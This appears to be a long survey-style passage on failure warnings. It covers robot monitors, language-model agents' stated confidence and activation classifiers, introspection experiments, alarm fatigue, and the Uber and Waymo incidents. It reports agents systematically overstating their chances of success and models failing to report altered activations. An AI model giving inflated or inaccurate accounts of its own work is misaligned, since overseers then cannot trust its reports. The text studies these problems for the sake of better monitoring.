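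A second monitor is most useful if it catches failures that the first one misses, which is more likely when the two use different kinds of evidence. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether a policy's successive plans agree and also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. The first check can catch an arm that moves erratically, and the second can catch one that consistently repeats a useless movement. The survey concludes that "no single method detects every failure". For the worn fingers, a slip sensor in the gripper would probably add more than another network trained on the same images.

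## Warnings that language-model agents give about their own errors

A language-model agent works by reading and writing text. To fix a bug, for example, it reads files, runs commands and edits code until it submits a finished change, called a patch. People can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. They can also compute a warning from the probabilities it assigns to its words or from its hidden activations, as engineers do with robot policies.

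### Where the warnings come from

Researchers get a stated confidence by asking the agent, in its instructions, for a number from 0 to 100. This takes almost no extra effort and works even with models whose developers keep the activations private. But the number is generated text, and it doesn't have to match the agent's success rate.

Token probabilities come from the way the model writes. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. Perplexity summarises the probabilities $p_t$ of the $T$ tokens it picked:

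$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Suppose an agent books a flight with a command of ten tokens, one of which is the date. If the date has a probability of 0.1 and the other nine tokens have 0.99, the command's perplexity is 1.27. If all ten have 0.75, it is 1.33, so the command with the guessed date looks safer. Scoring each command by its least probable token would reveal the uncertain date. Neither score would flag a wrong date to which the model gave a probability of 0.99.

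Researchers can also run the agent several times and measure how much its final answers differ. Eight runs take eight times as much computation as one, and the score is available only after they all finish. If every run makes the same mistake, the answers agree and the measure misses it.

As with a robot policy, a classifier can be trained to predict failure from a language-model agent's hidden activations, using past runs with known outcomes. Here too, the classifier may recognise hard tasks instead of failing attempts.

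### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines in four files on average. One copy of a model did the task and a second copy estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could explore the existing code. During the work it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. It could read files but could not see test results. The table gives the average estimates.

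| When the model gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, with instructions to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |

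Estimates of success fell during the work by almost the same amount in successful and failed attempts, so the fall did little to distinguish them. Claude's average estimate dropped to 17%, below its real success rate, then rose to 61% once there was a finished patch to look at. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.64 for every row and model. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, most of the differences within that range could be due to chance.

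Instructions to find bugs brought all three models' average estimates closer to the actual success rate. In one case, a patch that later failed added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after finding that a later function would still leave the field out. But lower estimates are only useful if they fall more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points for failures and 11 for successes, so the instructions lowered them without making the model better at picking out bad patches. Gemini's fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. This suggests a real improvement for those two models, though neither difference was statistically significant. The bug search also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

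Recalibration is an easier way to correct the average. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a conversion from GPT's ordinary estimates to the observed success rate, the average gap fell from 42 points to one. The converted estimates ranked tasks as poorly as the originals, so they must have been close to 35% for most tasks. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports the same problem for generated programs, where recalibrated uncertainty scores gave little information beyond the overall pass rate.

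It isn't clear why the estimates are so high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found stated confidence consistently above the success rate, and suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates in the table were about as inflated before any work had begun. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks.

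### Confidence in an abandoned plan

Stated confidence did much better in a test on web research, but only at the end of each run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models three sets of difficult questions and had them state their confidence at every step. At the last step, this confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat all four scores based on token probabilities for every model and question set. They also tried scores based on eight repeated runs with two of the models, and stated confidence beat those on two of the three question sets.

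Halfway through a run, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even at 90% none reached 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction during a run. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught Nobel laureates, and then combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these searches and rose to 95% after it found the right man. The early confidence values reflected searches that it later dropped. In one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change.

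Halfway through the runs, an alarm that went off whenever confidence was below 90% caught 96% of the failures with a precision of 64%. That precision is only slightly above the 62% of runs that failed, so the alarm must have gone off in most of the successful runs too. At the last step, it caught 76% of the failures with a precision of 88%.

Early confidence was more informative on 89 command-line tasks, where three models' estimates halfway through had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, perhaps because the files they had already altered limited what they could do next. Halfway estimates were less informative on SWE-bench Pro (0.51 to 0.64), so this advantage doesn't extend to all coding work.

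### Classifiers that detect wrong commands

Agents act through tool calls, which are commands to other programs. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 18 open models at the last token of each call, early enough for a monitor to use them before the command runs. They then fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the call was wrong.

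For most models, the classifiers' AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. It was about 0.06 higher for the largest models, with 70 billion parameters, than for those with about 8 billion. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.80 for the large models and 0.62 for the small ones. The classifiers also detected kinds of error absent from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many of the models. For example, one trained on wrong values and missing arguments could detect invented tool names.

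This is useful because a checking program can catch an invented tool name but not a plausible wrong date. However, the calls were short and clearly specified. Each model made 750 calls, of which 225 were for testing, and the analysis included only models that got more than 80% right. Each classifier's main test therefore contained fewer than 45 errors.

Longer reasoning can weaken a classifier that predicts a model's success from its internal activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses activations recorded before the model starts its answer. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76. The reasoning may change the course of the answer after the activations are recorded.

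### New tasks and hard tasks

Predicting that a whole run will fail is harder than checking one command, but published scores can still be high. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for predicting failure from the activations of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, after one round of a text-based crafting game.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, explain how a high AUROC can mislead. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor gives every attempt at the easier task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the harder task a 90% chance. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts but only 0.5 within either task, because every attempt at the same task gets the same score.

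With more tasks, the overall figure depends almost entirely on difficulty. Let $w$ be the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which both runs attempt the same task. Then

$$A_{\text{overall}} = w\,A_{\text{same task}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different tasks}}$$

In a collection of 500 programming tasks with ten attempts at each, $w$, the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts were at the same task, was about 0.0007. Improving a monitor from chance to perfect at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task would therefore raise its overall AUROC by less than 0.0004.

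Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested activation classifiers on runs in this collection from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They fitted the classifiers to activations after one, three, five or ten turns and tested them on tasks left out of the fitting. Between attempts at the same task, AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, close to the chance level of 0.5. A weak signal may exist, but the Laguna data rule out values of about 0.554 or more. A simple predictor based on the length of the run so far beat the best Laguna classifier on overall AUROC and was also at chance within tasks. On new tasks, then, the classifiers mostly estimated difficulty. That can help someone decide which tasks to give an agent, but it gives little reason to stop one attempt at a task and let another continue.

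The same caution applies to the 0.85 for stated confidence in web research. That figure comes from comparing answers to different questions, so part of it may come from the agent recognising hard questions.

Signs of failure appear later in a run, especially with weaker models. A classifier that used the text and actions of older Llama models, but not their activations, improved its score from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In a comparison of 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. A monitor tested on a current agent may therefore do worse on a more capable successor, although the models differed in more than capability.

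### Noticing altered activations

A model might also warn that something has gone wrong in its own computation. Researchers test this by disturbing the computation themselves, so they know whether a warning is correct.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) tested whether models can detect patterns added to their own activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the resulting pattern, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength,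 and made no false reports in 100 control trials.

Claude usually reported nothing when the injection was weak. At high strengths, the injected word took over its answers, so injecting "poetry" made Claude talk about poetry without reporting the injection. Claude reported random patterns only when they were about four times as strong as the word patterns, and even then it reported only 9 in 100.

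The explanation beforehand also mattered. Without it, when Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Claude said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection hinted at the right word. Used as an unprompted alarm, these answers would have a high false alarm rate and would rarely indicate what was wrong.

Later experiments on open models suggest that training affects how readily a model reports a disturbance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength and made no false reports. The researchers then removed a pattern of activations that normally leads the model to refuse requests. The detection rate rose to 63.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.3%, but the model both reported the injection and named the right word in only 24.1% of trials.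 Before its final training, the same model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

A model can also answer "no" when its activations contain evidence for a "yes". In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations for an earlier part of a conversation, then asked the model whether this had happened. The chance of a "yes" was 0.3%, barely above the 0.2% without an alteration, although the activations contained clear signs of one. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might detect alterations, the chance of a correct "yes" rose to 39.9%, while false reports increased by only 0.6%.

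In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could detect disturbances that carried no meaning. They added random numbers (noise) to the activations for one sentence or set some of them to zero (dropout), then asked the models whether a disturbance had been applied. Without one, the models said yes at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most said yes at least 95.9% of the time for noise and at least 66% for dropout. At those strengths, they still correctly answered at least 95% of simple questions about the disturbed sentences, so models can report a disturbance before it does obvious damage.

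### Why a mistake is harder to notice

A pattern injected into a model's activations doesn't fit the surrounding text, and the model can react to that mismatch without identifying its cause. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt describing the model as obsessed with some word. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. They still couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer. Their reports seem to indicate that something is unusual without identifying what, much as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score does.

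An ordinary mistake may produce no unusual activations, so detecting foreign activations doesn't help an agent find it. Suppose an agent assumes that the dates in a file put the day first, when they put the month first. It reads the file and writes tidy code that runs without an error message. Its activations fit the text and one another, so it can find the mistake only by checking its assumption against outside evidence, in this case the file's documentation.

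Models can fail to report a disturbance even when it changes their behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected "pain" states that altered what models did and could be read from their activations. The models reported these states barely more often than matched controls did, and the only excess was 2.2 percentage points.

Models also don't always notice ordinary mistakes when they reread the work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used 2,620 runs of coding, science and computer-use agents in which people had marked the first mistake. Invalid actions were the most common errors, but most resulted from an earlier mistake, so an alarm triggered by an invalid action will often come late. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could not reliably find where the runs first went wrong.

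## What people and fallback systems do with the alarm

An accurate alarm prevents harm only if a person or backup system responds in time and the response helps. The alarm can fail to protect anyone because it comes too late, people ignore it, a filter holds it back, or the response makes no difference.

### What frequent false alarms do to people

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems with the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false.

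Even correct alarms often required no action. The nurses confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 93% of these episodes were too short to need treatment, leaving about 12 that might have needed it.

Staff who hear this many alarms can stop reacting to them, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose death was reported in the news in 2010. Several low heart rate alarms went off before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them.

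The San Francisco study counted only alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* also measured responses, with 30 care providers. Half worked with the default settings and half with settings adjusted to the patients' conditions. The second group had fewer alarms and answered a larger share of them. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established its size or agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue. *From perception to response*, a review of patient monitoring, recommends that studies report how often staff acknowledged an alert, checked the patient and then acted.

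### How reliable an alarm has to be

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 12 studies that compared people working with and without an imperfect automated aid. The aid tended to help if it was right more than 65% of the time. The 65% threshold is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable link between an aid's precision and its benefit.

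The share of correct answers also depends on what the testers count. Rein and colleagues applied their estimate to a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The tool was well above 65% if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it rightly ignored, and below 39% if they gave it none. (By the generous count, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99% correct on an arm that fails 1% of the time.)

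In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), drivers did not benefit from a warning that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam videos, all of which contained a hazard, and indicated which side it was on. Beeps sped up their responses, and earlier beeps helped more. The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added videos without a hazard, so some beeps were false alarms. These drivers detected hazards no faster and no more often with beeps than without them, whether 80% or 50% of the beeps were correct.

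The 50% result is unsurprising, because half of the videos contained a hazard and those beeps carried no information. The 80% result is more worrying, though drivers correctly located about 93% of the hazards, which may have been too easy for a warning to help much.

People may tolerate missed faults better than false alarms, up to a point. *Operators׳ adaptation to imperfect automation* tested alarms that were prone to misses, with reliabilities from 69% to 94%. All of them improved monitoring, but with the least reliable one, people had to pay more attention and did relatively worse on a second task. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, which tested student pilots, instead concludes that systems prone to misses are the harmful ones. The pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but a system with four false alerts for every miss still improved their accuracy.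 These results don't support a single minimum reliability for every task.

### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as yellow for "possibly faulty" and red for "faulty". In theory, people can save their attention for alarms that are probably real.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students. An automatic check raised 68 alerts for 100 containers of a chemical, 30 of which were defective. The students had five seconds per container to decide whether to repair it. They could not inspect the containers and had to do arithmetic as a second task. The alarm systems had the same underlying accuracy and differed only in the number of levels. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the response counts and the precision of each colour.

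| Levels | Alerts the students acted on | Needless repairs | Defects ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only (43% real) | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Red (88% real) and yellow (29%) | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 10 | 12 |
| Red (88%), amber (50%) and yellow (18%) | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 9 |

Both likelihood alarms reduced needless repairs, but Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed defects, which are the more dangerous mistake in most workplaces.

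The students were reasonable to ignore many of the alarms in the first row. A needless repair and a missed defect each lost them two points, so a repair was worthwhile only if the container was probably defective. The red-only alarm was right 43% of the time, so the students would have scored higher by ignoring it every time, which would have made it useless.

Nearly everyone with three colours treated yellow as no alarm, so Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that a single alarm with a stricter threshold might work as well. An alarm that went off only for the containers marked red or amber in the table's last row would raise 34 alerts, about 23 of them real, and miss seven defects. People who acted on every alert would miss only those seven. The red-only alarm in the table missed one defect, but the students ignored its alerts for about 13 more.

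*Do we really need more stages* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared a three-colour alarm with a loose single alarm and a stricter one. Both the three-colour alarm and the stricter single alarm helped people tell real faults from false alarms better than the loose one did. With the stricter alarm, person and alarm together missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more. This seriously complicates the smoke detector principle, which assumes that people respond to every alarm. If false alarms make people stop responding, a lower threshold can leave more faults unaddressed.

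Other studies disagree about the value of extra levels. Wiczorek and Manzey's earlier experiment, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that a likelihood alarm improved trust and performance on both tasks. People did best when they could also check an alert against the raw data. These checks took time away from the other task with a single-level alarm, but not with a likelihood alarm. The student pilots, however, gained nothing from a third level. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* found similar performance with yes-or-no and graded advice. People used the advice poorly whether it came as a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or words.

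### When many alarms come at once

One event can set off hundreds of correct alarms, which plant engineers call an alarm flood. In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive lists one among the causes of the accident at the Welsh oil refinery on 24 July 1994. It says the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control panel also gave no overview of the process and showed one valve as open when it was shut. More accurate alarms would have corrected the valve reading, but there would still have been too many for the operators to handle.

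A fleet of learned agents can overload its human helpers when many of the agents ask for help at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests came in a spike, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

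Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were or how many people were answering them, but an invented example shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number they receive to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 200 others ahead of it and waits ten minutes for an answer. So a staff that can handle four times the normal number of requests, which is plenty when cars need help independently, may be too small when they all need it for the same reason.

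A waiting car can also create more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled taxis blocked others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed with fewer requests, rather than asking about the same outage at every junction.

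### The delay in Uber's emergency braking

An automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Before the impact, the system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, but it suppressed braking for one second. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that Uber had designed the system to do this in such emergencies because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator in the driver's seat time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

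| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, who is pushing a bicycle across the road, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discards the record of her earlier positions |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision, and the one-second delay begins |
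| About 1 | The operator looks up from a phone |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

The delay used up five-sixths of the remaining time. But removing it alone might have changed little, because Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard when hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. The alert and the gradual slowdown would have started a second earlier. The system's limits also allowed braking force to build up only slowly. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as hard as those limits allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 miles per hour.

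The NTSB accepts that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, but concludes that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB also criticises Uber for poor risk assessment and oversight, and cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. A monitor that seldom raises an alarm can therefore leave people as unprepared as one that raises too many.

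Most of the time was lost before the delay began. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, which kept the record of the pedestrian's positions, the car recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber eventually removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash, so this doesn't show how many false alarms the delay had prevented at higher speeds. Delay timers in chemical plants also trade time for certainty, but a second rarely matters as much there.

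### Stopping, slowing, asking and switching

An automatic response avoids alarm fatigue, but each kind needs a different amount of warning and pays a different price for a false alarm.

| Response | Warning it needs | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Enough time to come to rest somewhere safe | A lost attempt, or a blocked road |
| Slow down | Less, if it starts on weak evidence | A short delay |
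| Ask a person | Time for somebody to become free, understand the problem and answer | Some of that person's time, and perhaps a slower reaction to the next alarm |
| Switch to another controller | Enough time for the new controller to recover from the current situation | A chance of spoiling a good attempt |

Stopping is safe only if the machine can safely stay where it is. Locking a robot arm's joints kept the arm inside its workspace in most of the barrier-monitor tests, but a driverless taxi that stops in a junction creates a new hazard. Slowing is less disruptive, and it helped the taxiing aircraft in the TaxiNet study stay on the runway somewhat more often. But it leaves the faulty controller in control, so it mainly gives that controller more time to correct itself.

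*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests how late a response can still work. The study saved the state of a simulated robot arm every eight or ten steps, then restored each state many times to try two responses. In one, the policy continued. In the other, the arm paused, let go of anything it was holding, drew back, and returned control to the policy. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at 50% or more.

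In one failed episode, the last recoverable state came at step 48, although the arm continued until the time limit at step 220. An alarm at step 60 would have been too late, even though it would have come 160 steps before the recorded failure. Of 66 failures by the policy OpenVLA-OFT, 14 had a recoverable state if the policy continued, and 34 did if a scripted recovery was also available. In other settings, the script made success less likely. The warning time available therefore depends on the response as well as on the fault.

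Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if every alarm stops the attempt and starts a new one. In simplified form, the highest worthwhile false alarm rate per successful episode is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{L}$$

Here $p$ is the share of episodes that fail, $d$ is the share of failures caught, $S$ is the time saved by stopping a failure early, and $L$ is the time lost to a false alarm.

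Suppose a kitchen arm takes 15 seconds to shelve a mug, 30 seconds to time out when it fails, and 30 seconds to reset. If it fails in 10% of attempts, it takes an average of 21.7 seconds per shelved mug without a monitor, including repeats. A perfect detector that stops each failure at the first step saves 30 seconds per failure. A false alarm halfway through a good attempt adds about 44 seconds, which is the 30-second reset plus an average of 21.7 seconds to shelve the mug, minus the 7.5 seconds left in the attempt. The monitor saves time only if its false alarm rate is below $\tfrac{1}{9} \times 30/44$, or about 7.5%. If the arm fails in only 1% of attempts, the limit drops to about 0.8%.

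On the simulated tasks in *RESCUE*, the limit for a perfect detector was between 2.0% and 3.3%. A real monitor, which measured the time since the arm last moved noticeably and had a 5% target for false alarms, increased the time spent per completed task compared with having no monitor. But these calculations count only time, and every failure in the study ended at the time limit. A failure that broke something or hurt someone would justify far more needless stops.

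### Task success with and without the response

Some interventions clearly help. In *Recova* (2026), recovery skills raised robots' success rate from 77.5% to 87.5% across four tasks. The gain was 15 percentage points each for stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced item blocks every later step, and five points for each of two mahjong tasks. Retraining the policy on human corrections had already raised success from 23.8% to 77.5%, so retraining prevented many more failures than the recovery skills did.

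*Body and Soul* (2026) shows that intervention can help or harm. A model called Astra monitored a robot policy from Xiaomi and could give it new instructions. With Astra, the robot completed about 55% of the scenes in which the policy alone had done steps in the wrong order or acted inconsistently, and 30% of those in which it had chosen the wrong object. But the robot failed in 11 scenes that the policy had completed alone, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In one, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

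A better alarm would not have prevented most of the remaining failures. In 48 scenes, the robot failed both with and without Astra. Astra had intervened in 46 of them, but the corrective grasp, the second try or the return of control went wrong. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes both missed alarms and unsuccessful recoveries in a system that starts a recovery when a policy's planned actions disagree. A bowl got stuck against a drawer while the plans still agreed, so no recovery began. In other attempts, the recovery started after the arm had dropped an object and moved on, or with too little time left to finish.

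Handing control to a different policy may not lead to recovery. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested policies from states in which something had already gone wrong. Policies that did well from a normal start didn't always recover well, and the best policy varied with the type of problem and the stage of the task. Engineers who choose a backup by its ordinary success rate may therefore pick the wrong one. Returning the robot to a state from before the errors had built up improved recovery, as did a short correction learned from other policies' successful attempts.
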